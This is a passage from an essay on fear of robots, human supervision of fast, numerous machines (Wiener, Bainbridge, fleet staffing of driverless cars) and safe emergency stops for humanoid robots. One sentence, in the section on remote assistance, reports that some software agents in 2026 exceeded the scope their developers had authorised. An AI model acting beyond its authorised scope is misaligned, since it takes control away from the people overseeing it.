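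People who had heard that the robots could disobey saw robots in general as a greater threat, both to jobs and safety and to human uniqueness. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect on attitudes came from feeling threatened. Both kinds of threat accounted for part of it, but the realistic threats, to jobs and safety, often seemed to account for more.

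The experiment varied autonomy and the ability to disobey together, but a robot can be autonomous without being able to disobey, like a vacuum cleaner that chooses its own route but stops when its owner presses the button. With only two groups, the experiment cannot show whether the claim of disobedience raised the sense of threat or the promise of obedience lowered it. The participants were all in the United States and only watched a video, so people elsewhere, or people who work beside robots, might react differently. The mediation result is weaker than the main result because people who already disliked robots may have reported more threats because of that dislike.

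Stapels and Eyssel's later experiment varied a robot's autonomy without having it disobey. Students read about VIVA, a planned home robot the height of a schoolchild. In one version it acted on its own, moving around, suggesting activities and going to its charger, while in the other it waited for commands. The students trusted both versions equally and listed about as many negative thoughts about each, but they liked the autonomous one more. They also reported more inner conflict about it, 4.3 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for each student's comfort with technology.

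These results don't refute the earlier experiment, because the two differed in many ways. The most independent thing VIVA did was propose some music, and the students rated the autonomous version only slightly more autonomous than the other (4.6 against 4.2 out of seven). Together, the two experiments are compatible with the idea that people mind a machine that can refuse an order much more than one that takes some initiative. Testing this would require an experiment that varied autonomy and obedience separately.

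Appearance also matters. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent* (2025) describes an experiment in which 369 people watched videos of café robots that looked mechanical, humanoid or almost human, and worked under supervision or fully autonomously. People were least willing to use the almost-human robot, especially when it was autonomous, and a sense of threat to human identity partly explained their reluctance. This is close to Asimov's idea that suspicion of robots grows with their resemblance to humans, though watching a video of a robot serving coffee is very different from living with one.

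Human qualities in robots don't always put people off. In *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025), people who had watched videos suggesting that robots could have conscious minds were more comfortable with robots in shops and restaurants, even though they saw them as a greater threat to human distinctiveness. The videos made no clear difference to how much people saw robots as a threat to jobs (rated above 6 on average) or to safety (a little above 4).

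### What people do to robots

People also act on their views of robots, sometimes by attacking machines in public and perhaps by how they vote in regions with many robots. In 2015, attackers in Philadelphia dismembered and beheaded hitchBOT, a robot built to hitchhike. In Chandler, Arizona, people attacked Waymo's driverless cars at least two dozen times in the two years after the company began testing there in 2017. They threw rocks, tried to force the cars off the road and threatened the people inside. Children have blocked robots, sworn at them and kicked them, even while the machines played requests to stop.

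Some attacks follow a particular grievance. In San Francisco in 2017, homeless people accused a security robot of harassment. Someone reportedly threw a tarpaulin over it, knocked it down and put barbecue sauce on its sensors, and the animal charity using it took it off the streets. In late 2025, a group vandalised a Waymo car in Los Angeles shortly after another Waymo had reportedly killed a cat in San Francisco, though the timing alone does not prove that the cat's death was the motive.

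An attack shows that somebody was willing to damage a robot, but not that they feared it. A frightened person might keep away instead, and a child who kicks a robot to see what it does is probably not frightened. Some attackers may want to impress friends, and others may be targeting the company that owns the robot. The cases also can't show how common hostility is, because news outlets report the beheading of a robot but not the thousands of times people walked past one. Two dozen attacks in two years might be many or few, depending on how often the cars met people.

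### Common fears and rare ones

Stapels and Eyssel's lists are useful here because the students wrote down their own worries instead of choosing from a researcher's list. The students made 576 negative entries. The table below sorts these worries, along with survey results, by the five losses of control.

| Loss of control | Fears people report | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Operator cannot direct or stop the machine | injury, malfunction | physical danger among the main worries about home humanoids (Altman Solon); 77 entries on technical trouble |
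| Control passes to another party | surveillance, data leaks, hacking | 143 entries on privacy and data security; 31 on abuse, such as hacking |
| Workers lose their say | robots take jobs | 70% of Europeans in 2012 and 2014 (Robohub) |
| Society cannot withdraw its machines | dependence | 81 entries on loss of autonomy, such as depending on the robot |
| Machines pursue aims that no person set | robots act on their own against people | 22 entries on realistic threats, such as the robot "becoming autonomous" |

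Jobs, privacy and injury are the common fears. People rarely mention a robot uprising when they choose their own words, and even the 22 entries in the last row may include other dangers. Privacy came first partly because the students were thinking about a robot with cameras in their home, and jobs hardly arise with a companion robot. Workers might also mention an uprising more often if asked about it directly. The experiment by Złotowski and colleagues suggests that people react strongly to the idea of a disobedient robot once somebody raises it.

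Two of the five losses are poorly measured. Asking whether robots take jobs does not show whether workers mind having no say in how their employer uses robots. The students worried about depending on a robot in their own lives, not about whether a whole society could still manage without its machines. Other fears match none of the five losses, such as the fear that robots will replace human contact (54 entries on inhumanity, 33 on isolation).

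### Whether the fear is irrational

Someone who calls the fear of robots irrational has to say which fear they mean. Showing that the feared event is unlikely isn't enough, because people can reasonably misjudge a danger if nobody has given them the facts. The critic would need to show that people overestimate the danger, that they could have known better, and that they keep believing it when they see evidence against it.

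Watson claims that safety has historically improved when automated control replaced human control, and that engineers can simulate a driverless car's emergency decisions thousands of times and trace them afterwards, which nobody can do with a human driver. If he is right, someone who fears a driverless taxi but not a human driver has probably misjudged the risk. His argument concerns injuries, so it doesn't show that fears about jobs or privacy are mistaken.

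Some evidence suggests that fear of robots depends on something other than danger. People accept robots in a stock room more readily than at a checkout, although stock rooms are hardly safer. They also dislike robots that look almost human, though looks alone don't make a machine dangerous. Many people who expect robots to take other people's jobs but not their own may be underestimating the risk to themselves.

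The summary of the European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (2017) reports that people who are better informed about technology, or use it more, tend to view it more positively. Ignorance may cause fear, but people who like technology are also more likely to read about it and buy it. Attitudes did not improve between 2012 and 2017, as robots became more common. Most Europeans thought robots were good for society but wanted them managed, and their views depended on the task.

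A mistaken fear can also point to a missing safeguard. Suppose a woman is afraid that her new humanoid robot will turn against her. A technician could truthfully tell her that it has no such intention. But if its only stop button is on its back, she can't reach the button while the robot is gripping her arm, so her fear has led her to a real defect. The same may be true of the San Francisco robot. A machine can't mean to harass anyone, but people decided where it would patrol and whom it would watch, and the people sleeping there may have had no say.

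Some fears are misplaced because a safeguard already exists. Many people who are nervous in lifts imagine the cable snapping, but lifts have brakes that grip the rails if the car falls too fast. One can test a fear by asking what would prevent the feared event, then checking whether the machine has that safeguard and whether it works. Fear of losing human uniqueness is harder to test this way, because no stop button or inspection would remove it.

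## Whether people can supervise machines that are faster and more numerous than they are

One common safeguard against a robot's mistakes is a supervisor, a person who watches one or more machines and may step in but does not control them continuously. Supervision works only if the person notices the mistake, understands it and acts before it causes harm. The machine may move too fast for that, or the supervisor may have too many machines to watch. A machine may also work well for so long that the supervisor stops paying attention. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described the problem of speed as early as 1960.

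### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked a belief he attributed to the man in the street. On this view, nothing comes out of a machine that people have not put in, so people can always interfere with it. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. His argument has four steps:

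1. Within a limited range of tasks, machines act much faster and more precisely than people.
2. People may eventually understand whatever a machine does, but understanding it can take longer than the machine needs to finish.
3. A machine carries out the purpose that people put into it, which may differ from the one they had in mind.
4. If people cannot interfere effectively once the machine is running, a badly chosen purpose may do its damage before anyone corrects it.

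The first step does not require machines to be cleverer than people. Wiener illustrated the second step with a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react. He thought machines that learn make this problem worse. The checkers programs of his time gave numerical weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, and chose the move with the best total. Learning versions also reviewed earlier games and adjusted the weights to match the winning ones. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of play they were clearly better than the people who had programmed them. Although the programmers had chosen the factors, they could no longer foresee the tactics.

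Wiener also saw that being able to stop a machine is not enough, because someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it. Similarly, a patient with ataxia may have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because he cannot sense his body's position.

For the third step, Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compared this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation after factory machinery kills his son. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a running machine had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

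The bottle factory was slow by human standards. The owner had six months to act and lacked only the news that his bottles were not selling, which a weekly stock report would have given him. A machine is too fast to supervise when it does its damage before someone has both the information and the time to respond. A report would not help a worker in the path of a robot arm moving at two metres a second, because the arm covers half a metre in a quarter of a second. A cart rolling at walking pace across twenty metres of empty floor is much easier to stop. Wiener's warning therefore applies to machines that people can't interrupt in time, and which machines those are has to be checked one by one.

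Wiener also made a weaker argument, comparing machines with slaves. A slave owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. But a clever slave disobeys because he has wishes of his own, and the bottle factory causes trouble without having any wishes.

### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* four months later. In a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and, apart from the occasional malfunction, puts out nothing that has not been put in. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones that follow from the programmer's rules. The newspapers presented this as reassurance from industry. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new* shows a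 1960 article headlined "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World".

Samuel was right that the aims come from people. Somebody set the factory to maximise production, and that person can answer for it, which would not be true if the factory had a will of its own. This is a good reply to the comparison with slaves, but it does not answer the other argument, in which Wiener's factory causes trouble by doing exactly what its owner told it to do.

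His principle that nothing comes out which has not gone in is also little help to a supervisor, because people can put something into a machine without knowing what will come out. A checkers program and its record of past games determine every move it makes, yet it can still beat its programmer. A robot with a learned model is even harder to predict from what people put into it.

Two decades later, Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and wrote that Wiener had developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. Samuel was commenting on a calmer 1952 paper, in which Wiener saw no great harm in computers. He attributed this calm partly to Wiener's belief that computers would always be severely limited, a belief that later progress disproved. But if that belief kept Wiener calm, the growing power of computers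 gave him reason to worry more. Samuel could fairly say that computers had done a lot of good by 1981, but most of them only processed information, so their record does not refute a warning about machines that people can't interrupt in time.

Wiener and Samuel were closer in their views than the headlines suggested. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness", meaning people's failure to think about what machines can and cannot do. Samuel could have accepted that, but they still disagreed about whether people who do think carefully can always step in.

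### What automation leaves to the operator

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines the people whose job is to step in. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She used "irony" to mean circumstances that produce the direct opposite of what one might expect. Designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, but they leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are the hardest.

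Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need for hard cases. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. Physical skills decline without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only watched for a few years may have become an inexperienced one. He takes over when something has gone wrong and he needs more skill than usual. If the readings then swing about, he can't easily tell whether the fault is in the plant or in his own handling.

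Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge compares it to a school subject that someone has not thought about since passing the exam. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people learn how a process behaves by trying things and seeing the result. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her time were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The same could happen in a warehouse, where a packer who spent ten years lifting boxes can probably tell from across the room that a robot has gripped one badly, but a successor hired to watch the robots may never have packed a box.

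An operator also needs to know what state the machine is in, how it got there and where it is heading, which researchers now call situation awareness. Bainbridge reported that manual operators would come to the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to build up this knowledge. Someone who has to take over from an automatic system in an emergency has no such time and must decide on very little information.

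More than thirty years later, *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a paper that reuses Bainbridge's title, still suggested research into the issues she raised. Her idea that a solution can make the problem bigger may also apply to training, procedures and design, the main tools for helping people work with machines, as Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*.

### Attention and trust

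People are bad at watching for rare faults. According to Bainbridge, the psychologist Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, showed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. One traditional remedy for inattention is to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

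The half-hour limit applies to uneventful watching, not to concentration in general. A person who answers requests all day may stay alert for longer, but is not watching for faults that nobody has reported.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automatic system reports or recommends without checking it enough. A supervisor may approve a wrong suggestion, or miss a fault because no alarm went off. Bainbridge did not use the term, but observed that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Such trust is hard to call careless, because if a robot has made 9,999 correct movements, checking the next one will almost certainly turn up nothing.

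Checking a computer's decisions can also be what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the computer decides faster than an operator and uses more information, the operator cannot follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But the company may have installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, in which case the operator has no good basis for overruling it.

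Too little trust in automation also causes problems. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse when a computer assisted the operator. The operators still made the decisions themselves, and checking the computer added to their work. She also knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual. The operators may have been protecting their skills or may just have been bored.

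Automatic systems can also hide faults, because a controller that compensates for a developing problem keeps the readings normal until it can compensate no further. For example, a robot arm with a worn gripper might squeeze harder each day and then drop a crate without visible warning. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse.

### The arithmetic of many machines

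A company that needs one full-time supervisor per robot saves little labour, so it has a reason to have each person supervise many. Fan-out is the number of robots one person can look after. A simple formula divides the time a robot can run unattended by the time each intervention takes, and adds one for the robot the person is helping. If a robot runs for 57 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the fan-out is 57 ÷ 3 + 1 = 20.

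The result depends heavily on how often robots make mistakes. Rachman and colleagues imagine a robot that gets 99% of its 10,000 daily movements right. If it works around the clock, it makes a mistake about every fourteen minutes. The table shows how much work 20 such robots would create for their supervisors if each mistake took a person three minutes to correct.

| Movements that go right | Mistakes per robot per day | Mistakes by 20 robots per day | Human work per day |
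|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 2,000 | 100 hours |
| 99.76% | 24 | 480 | 24 hours |
| 99.9% | 10 | 200 | 10 hours |
| 99.99% | 1 | 20 | 1 hour |

If the 20 robots got 99% of their movements right, they would keep more than four people busy day and night. One person on duty would be enough only if each robot got 99.76% right, or stayed at 99% but corrected about three quarters of its mistakes itself. At 99.99%, there is only an hour of work a day, which creates the problem Bainbridge described: the supervisor has too little to do, but must still find the one mistake each robot makes in 10,000 movements.

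An automatic alarm can be less useful when a robot rarely makes mistakes, because most of the alarms may be false. Suppose a robot makes 10,000 movements a day, and its alarm catches every mistake but also wrongly flags 1% of good movements. If the robot is right 99% of the time, there are 100 real alarms and 99 false ones a day. If it is right 99.99% of the time, there is one real alarm and about 100 false ones. A supervisor who has learned that alarms are nearly always false may well ignore the real one.

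The formula also assumes ideal conditions. Twenty robots that each need three minutes an hour take up all sixty minutes, so the supervisor can never take a break and requests must arrive exactly one after another. Real requests bunch together. If they arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait of about nine minutes before the supervisor reaches a stopped robot, or about two minutes with ten robots. If the supervisor needs an extra minute per request to work out what is going on, the fan-out drops from 20 to 15.

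The formula fails when many robots stop for the same reason, such as a faulty software update, a lost network connection or a power cut that puts out every traffic light in a city. A power cut affects human drivers too, but each car has a person in it who can deal with the junction. Robots of the same model running the same software are especially likely to fail together. If all 20 robots stop at once, the last one waits 57 minutes for help, so staffing for the average hour is not enough. The acceptable wait also depends on the machine, since a driverless car stopped in a fast lane needs help much sooner than a robot vacuum cleaner stuck in a hallway.

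### Who looks after driverless cars and trucks

Driverless vehicles are a good test of these calculations because they are robots that already rely on remote staff. In February 2026, the US senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, but they all refused to disclose how often people help their vehicles, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). The table shows what six of them disclosed. The delays are average one-way times for a signal between vehicle and staff, in milliseconds (ms).

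| Company | Can remote staff drive the vehicle? | Staffing and shifts | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | no | numbers not given; 12-hour shifts | not given |
| May Mobility | no | "relatively small number"; shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes | 100–140 ms |
| Motional | no | numbers not given; one centre in Las Vegas | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | no | numbers not given | 200 ms |
| Tesla | yes, at up to 10 mph as a last resort | numbers not given; about 7.5 hours of active work per shift | not given |
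| Waymo | no, but can prompt a stopped car to leave a fast lane at 2 mph | about 70 on duty for some 3,000 vehicles | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from the Philippines |

Waymo is the only one of the six whose figures can be used to calculate the number of vehicles per agent. According to Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 per agent. The ratio on the road is lower, since some cars are always charging or parked. By the fan-out formula, one person can look after 43 vehicles if each runs without help for 42 times as long as an intervention takes. If an intervention takes 30 seconds, each car has to run for 21 minutes between requests.

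Waymo's figures also imply a limit on how much help its cars get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and the cars make more than 400,000 trips a week. If the agents never paused, they could spend at most about 1 minute 46 seconds on the average trip. The true average must be lower, and it could come from several very short requests per trip or one long request every twenty trips. Nobody outside the company has checked these figures.

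The companies gave reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles ask for help. Waymo wrote that the raw number of requests is immaterial to how well its system performs, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. May Mobility replied that companies measure such things differently, so a comparison could mislead. These are fair objections to ranking the companies by that figure, but not good reasons to keep it from a regulator who wants to know whether 70 people are enough, since Waymo itself tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. Markey's report is a politician's criticism of the industry, and its tone is in places harsher than the evidence warrants, but the companies' letters support it on this point.

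Waymo's agents provide remote assistance, which differs from supervision because they do not watch the cars. When a car's software is uncertain, it sends a question to a pool of agents. One of them answers, usually within seconds, and the software determines whether to use the answer. This partly solves the problem of attention, because agents respond to events instead of staring at a quiet screen. It also suits people who have not been following the traffic, provided that the question is narrow enough to answer from the camera images.

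Waymo's use of remote agents also takes account of Wiener's point about speed. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres a second, so an answer that takes several seconds comes too late to avoid a collision, and Waymo does not use its agents for that. The transmission delays that Markey's report criticises matter less than the time a person needs to think. At that speed, a car travels about 3.5 metres during a 250 ms delay. The report cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving dangerous, but five of the six companies in the table do not let staff drive remotely. The report identifies no research or federal standard that sets a delay limit for remote advice.

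The main weakness of this arrangement is that people are alerted only to problems the machine detects. A car can request help when it is unsure whether a road is closed, but nothing prompts it to do so if it has mistaken a closed road for an open one. The same applies to a warehouse robot that wrongly registers its grip on a box as secure. In several incidents in 2026, software agents also exceeded the scope their developers had authorised. This is evidence about the kind of model that may come to control robots, not about robots themselves.

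All seven companies gave assurances that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. Markey's report raises the possibility that the agent lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images, but does not establish either. The licence question arises because about half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines and need only a local licence. Whatever the cause, the car failed to catch a person's mistake, which is the reverse of the usual worry.

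Automation bias could arise here too. Agents at May Mobility and Motional may approve a plan the vehicle proposes, which is quicker than working one out, and neither company's letter gives the share of proposals that agents reject. If agents approved nearly every plan, the vehicles might be planning well, or the agents might barely check them. A company could find out which by occasionally inserting a bad plan in a simulation and counting how many agents catch it. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the failure rate in live operation, because operators would stop trusting the system.

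### Taking the blame

After an accident, people look for whoever was supposed to be watching. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who is blamed for the failure of a system they had little power to control. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. When the nearest human takes the blame, the system and the organisation behind it are protected.

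The operator Bainbridge describes is easy to blame for an accident. He is bored and out of practice, and he has seconds to deal with a fault that nobody foresaw. An investigator can truthfully report that he had the authority to intervene and didn't. But designers chose what to automate, and managers decided how many machines he watched and how much training he got. Bainbridge notes that designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and that people who have collected data on these errors are reluctant to publish it.

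The companies' letters describe different ways of responding to human error. When May Mobility identifies a session that an agent could have handled better, it turns the event into a training simulation and counsels the agent. It dismisses the agent if the problem persists or is severe enough despite repeated correction. Aurora investigates the cause of the error and may change its tools or procedures as a result. May Mobility's letter does not mention changing its tools, though the company may do so. A company that only corrects or replaces the agent could leave a confusing screen in place for the next one.

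Waymo insists that its system does all the driving, which should make it harder to shift blame onto an agent who advises the car. If the car can reject bad advice, the company is also responsible for the advice it accepts. The school bus case will show whether Waymo applies this reasoning when it is inconvenient.

A supervisor who had enough time and information but was drunk at work is at fault, rather than in a moral crumple zone. The companies therefore have good reason to test for alcohol and drugs. But if a careful, well-trained person with the same screen and the same number of machines would probably have failed too, most of the blame belongs to whoever set up the job. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition leads to a similar conclusion.

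### When supervision works

Supervision can work if the supervisor has time to act, good information, authority, a manageable workload and enough practice. A shortage of any one can make the others useless. For example, a well-trained supervisor may see the problem clearly but have only half a second to respond.

How much time a supervisor has to act depends on the machine and on how long it can safely be left alone. Bainbridge thought manual shutdown was usable if operators could leave the process alone for several minutes while they worked out what was happening. If shutdown is simple and cheap, she preferred to make it automatic. Some driverless vehicles, for example, come to a controlled stop on their own when they lose their connection. The supervisor's job is much easier if the machine can reach a safe state without help.

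Supervisors need to see what a machine is doing and what it should be doing. Bainbridge suggested displaying target values alongside actual ones, and using alarms for rare events that need a quick response. She argued that if people have to check a computer's individual decisions, the computer must use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. This is difficult with a learned model because it doesn't provide a chain of reasons that people can read. A company can still make the machine slow down before risky movements, or show its plan before carrying it out.

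Supervisors have authority over a machine only if they are allowed to stop it, have a means of doing so, and are not punished for a cautious stop that turns out to be unnecessary. Aurora tells its staff that it will not retaliate against anyone who reports fatigue or a safety concern, which partly meets these conditions. May Mobility's remote agents cannot override the vehicle. This prevents a mistaken agent, or an intruder using an agent's account, from driving a car into someone, but an agent who sees a danger the car has missed may be unable to make it stop. A company could reduce this conflict by letting remote staff order a safe stop but not steer.

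A manageable workload leaves some slack. A supervisor who can in theory handle 20 robots might be given 10, with colleagues on call in case all the robots stop at once. The work should also keep the supervisor alert, so long periods of uneventful watching need frequent breaks or an automatic alarm. May Mobility gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. That seems sensible for people who answer requests, but 75 minutes would be far too long to watch a screen on which nothing happens.

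Practice is the easiest condition to neglect because the effort comes long before any benefit. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them time on a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she recommended teaching general strategies instead of specific responses. She also found it odd to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide the intelligence. Operators learn less on the job when the machine works well, so those who run the most reliable systems may need the most training.

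The law can require a manufacturer to make human oversight possible, but an employer who wants to save on wages can still give one person too many machines to supervise. Adding staff doesn't help with failures that unfold within a few seconds. Bainbridge recommended a reliable automatic response to those failures, whatever it costs. She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

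## How a machine is stopped safely

When a failure happens too fast for a supervisor to react, automatic systems usually stop the machine. This protects people only if the machine stops early enough and ends up in a safe state. Cutting the power is enough for most factory robots, but it can make a two-legged robot more dangerous.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button on a yellow background, while a sensor triggers a protective stop, for example when someone opens a gate, interrupts a light beam or walks too close to a scanner. Protective stops may happen many times in an ordinary shift, and work can often resume once the person has left. The emergency stop is only a backup for dangers that the other safeguards miss, because it depends on a person's reactions. Releasing the button must not set the machine moving again,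 so restarting takes a separate action.

Engineers sort stops into three categories, which come from IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines.

| Category | What happens | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | power to the motors goes off at once | a serious fault in the controller |
| 1 | the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | a fast arm carrying a heavy crate |
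| 2 | the motors bring the machine to a controlled stop and the power stays on | a pause while a worker takes a part from the gripper |

A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, so it can succeed even when the software has failed, but a fast arm may swing off its path while braking. A category 1 stop usually keeps the arm on its path, but relies on the controller for a fraction of a second longer. After a category 2 stop, the arm is still ready to move, so it can resume immediately but could also move unexpectedly, and a separate monitor has to check that it stays still. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, which suits machines that are harmless without power but not those that need power to stay upright.

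### How far away a person has to be

A protective stop works only if the sensor detects the person while they are still far enough away. The minimum separation distance is

*S* = *v*ₚ × (*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ × *t*ᵣ + *b* + *m*

where *v*ₚ is the person's speed towards the robot, *t*ᵣ the time the system takes to react, *t*ₛ the time the robot takes to stop, *v*ᵣ the robot's speed, *b* its braking distance and *m* a margin for measurement errors and outstretched arms. The person keeps walking during both the reaction and the braking. The robot continues at full speed during the reaction and then covers its braking distance.

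Suppose a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk, while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre a second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the robot takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, covering 0.2 metres as it brakes. In that half second the person walks 0.8 metres, and the robot moves 0.1 metres before it starts braking. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the separation needed is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres. These numbers are illustrative, and a real installation needs measured values. The table changes one condition at a time and assumes that the robot always brakes equally hard.

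| Change to the example | Separation distance |
|---|---|
| none | 1.3 m |
| robot moves at 0.5 m/s | 0.8 m |
| robot moves at 2 m/s | 2.6 m |
| person runs at 3 m/s | 2.0 m |
| system takes 0.5 s to react | 2.3 m |
| no sensor; a person takes 1 s to press a button | 3.6 m |

Every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, which puts a learned model at a disadvantage if it takes longer than a light beam to detect somebody. The formula also assumes that the sensor detects the person, but in a home, a child may be half hidden behind a sofa in poor light. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder* (Koetsier, 2026), Erikk Cass of iMerit, which sells AI training data, describes such homes as the hardest case for humanoids. He has a commercial interest in the need for more data, but the difficulty is real.

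Home robots that work close to people need limits on speed and force, so that a collision is unlikely to injure anyone. Distance can't be the only safeguard, because a robot that had to stay 1.3 metres from people could not pass anyone in a narrow hallway or hand them a cup.

### Why a humanoid can't simply switch off

A fixed robot arm is bolted to the floor, and its joints usually have brakes that springs close when the current stops. Cutting the power therefore holds it in place. But the arm may drop its load if the gripper needs power, and the locked joints can keep a person trapped until someone releases the brakes.

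A robot that balances on two legs has to correct its posture constantly, so locking its joints does not keep it upright, just as a person frozen in mid-step would fall over. According to *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report by a study group of the engineers' association IEEE, current humanoids average 163 centimetres and 66 kilograms, and nearly all have hard shells. If one of average height toppled like a pole, its head would hit the floor at nearly 7 metres a second. In the worked example, the robot stops 0.2 metres from the person. If it then fell forwards, it would land on them, although the calculation and the sensor were both correct.

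The danger comes from the way the robot balances, so a humanoid on a wide wheeled base can stop much as a robot arm does. A legged robot needs a safe state in which it stays put without power. It is stable when its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. Kneeling enlarges that area and lowers the body, as does sitting if there is a sturdy chair or clear floor behind the robot. Both take time and working motors. Holding still is quicker, but the robot must keep balancing, so this suits a brief interruption better than a fault.

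Prather and Keller include five possible levels of behaviour after an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- **Level 0:** The power to every component goes off immediately.
- **Level 1:** Brakes absorb the robot's energy.
- **Level 2:** The robot curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is around it.
- **Level 3:** The robot checks its surroundings and then moves to a safe state. A more demanding version keeps enough power in the joints to do this after the main supply fails.
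- **Level 4:** The robot always moves in such a way that a collapse would not endanger anyone, for instance by keeping a posture from which it would fall away from people.

The levels are examples for a future standard, and a higher level is not automatically safer. A robot at level 3 needs working cameras and software, but someone may have pressed the button because the software has gone wrong. One solution would be a small, separate controller with its own battery that can only make the robot kneel. But kneeling can also hurt someone, such as a toddler holding on to the robot's leg. Safety standards commonly require that a stop create no new hazards, and a humanoid that swings an arm or steps sideways to avoid falling may create one.

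It is also hard to prove that such a stop is reliable. For the riskiest functions of industrial robots, ISO 10218 requires a reliability level corresponding to less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Engineers can estimate this for a door switch and a relay from the failure rates of their parts, but balance depends on the floor, the load and the push, so a robot can fall while every part is working. Prather and Keller recommend measuring how often the robot succeeds in varied tests, including some where testers deliberately knock it off balance and record the force of the impact. When they wrote in September 2025, no published standard had test methods specifically for humanoids.

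### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the main safety standards for robots. They are not laws, but companies have to follow them if customers or regulators demand certification, as Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a US trade group, points out in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026).

ISO 10218 covers industrial robots and their installation. Its 2025 edition, the first major revision since 2011, added cybersecurity measures and explicit requirements for the reliability of safety functions, according to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. It also incorporated the rules for collaborative robots, which work close to people, as The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025) explains. Those rules were previously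 in a separate 2016 document, ISO/TS 15066, which set out how to calculate separation distances and limited the pressure and force a robot may apply to different parts of the body. The part of ISO 10218 for robot makers does not apply where the public, people of all ages or non-working adults have access, according to ISO (2025).

ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, and ISO (2014) lists three types: mobile servants, physical assistants and robots that carry people. The standard requires makers to minimise the risk of a robot falling over, but for stability it refers to wheelchair standards, which don't deal with machines that balance or take steps. A revision extends the standard to service robots in homes and businesses and excludes industrial and medical uses. In June 2026, ISO listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval.

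In *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (IEEE Spectrum, 2026), the technology policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee criticises the revision for setting no limits, test methods or enforcement mechanisms suited to the complexities of people and robots working together. The complaint about enforcement is misdirected, since governments and customers are responsible for enforcing a voluntary standard. The complaint about limits and tests is more serious, because a maker can assess a risk carefully and still choose a lenient threshold, and a family cannot know whether another maker chose a stricter one.

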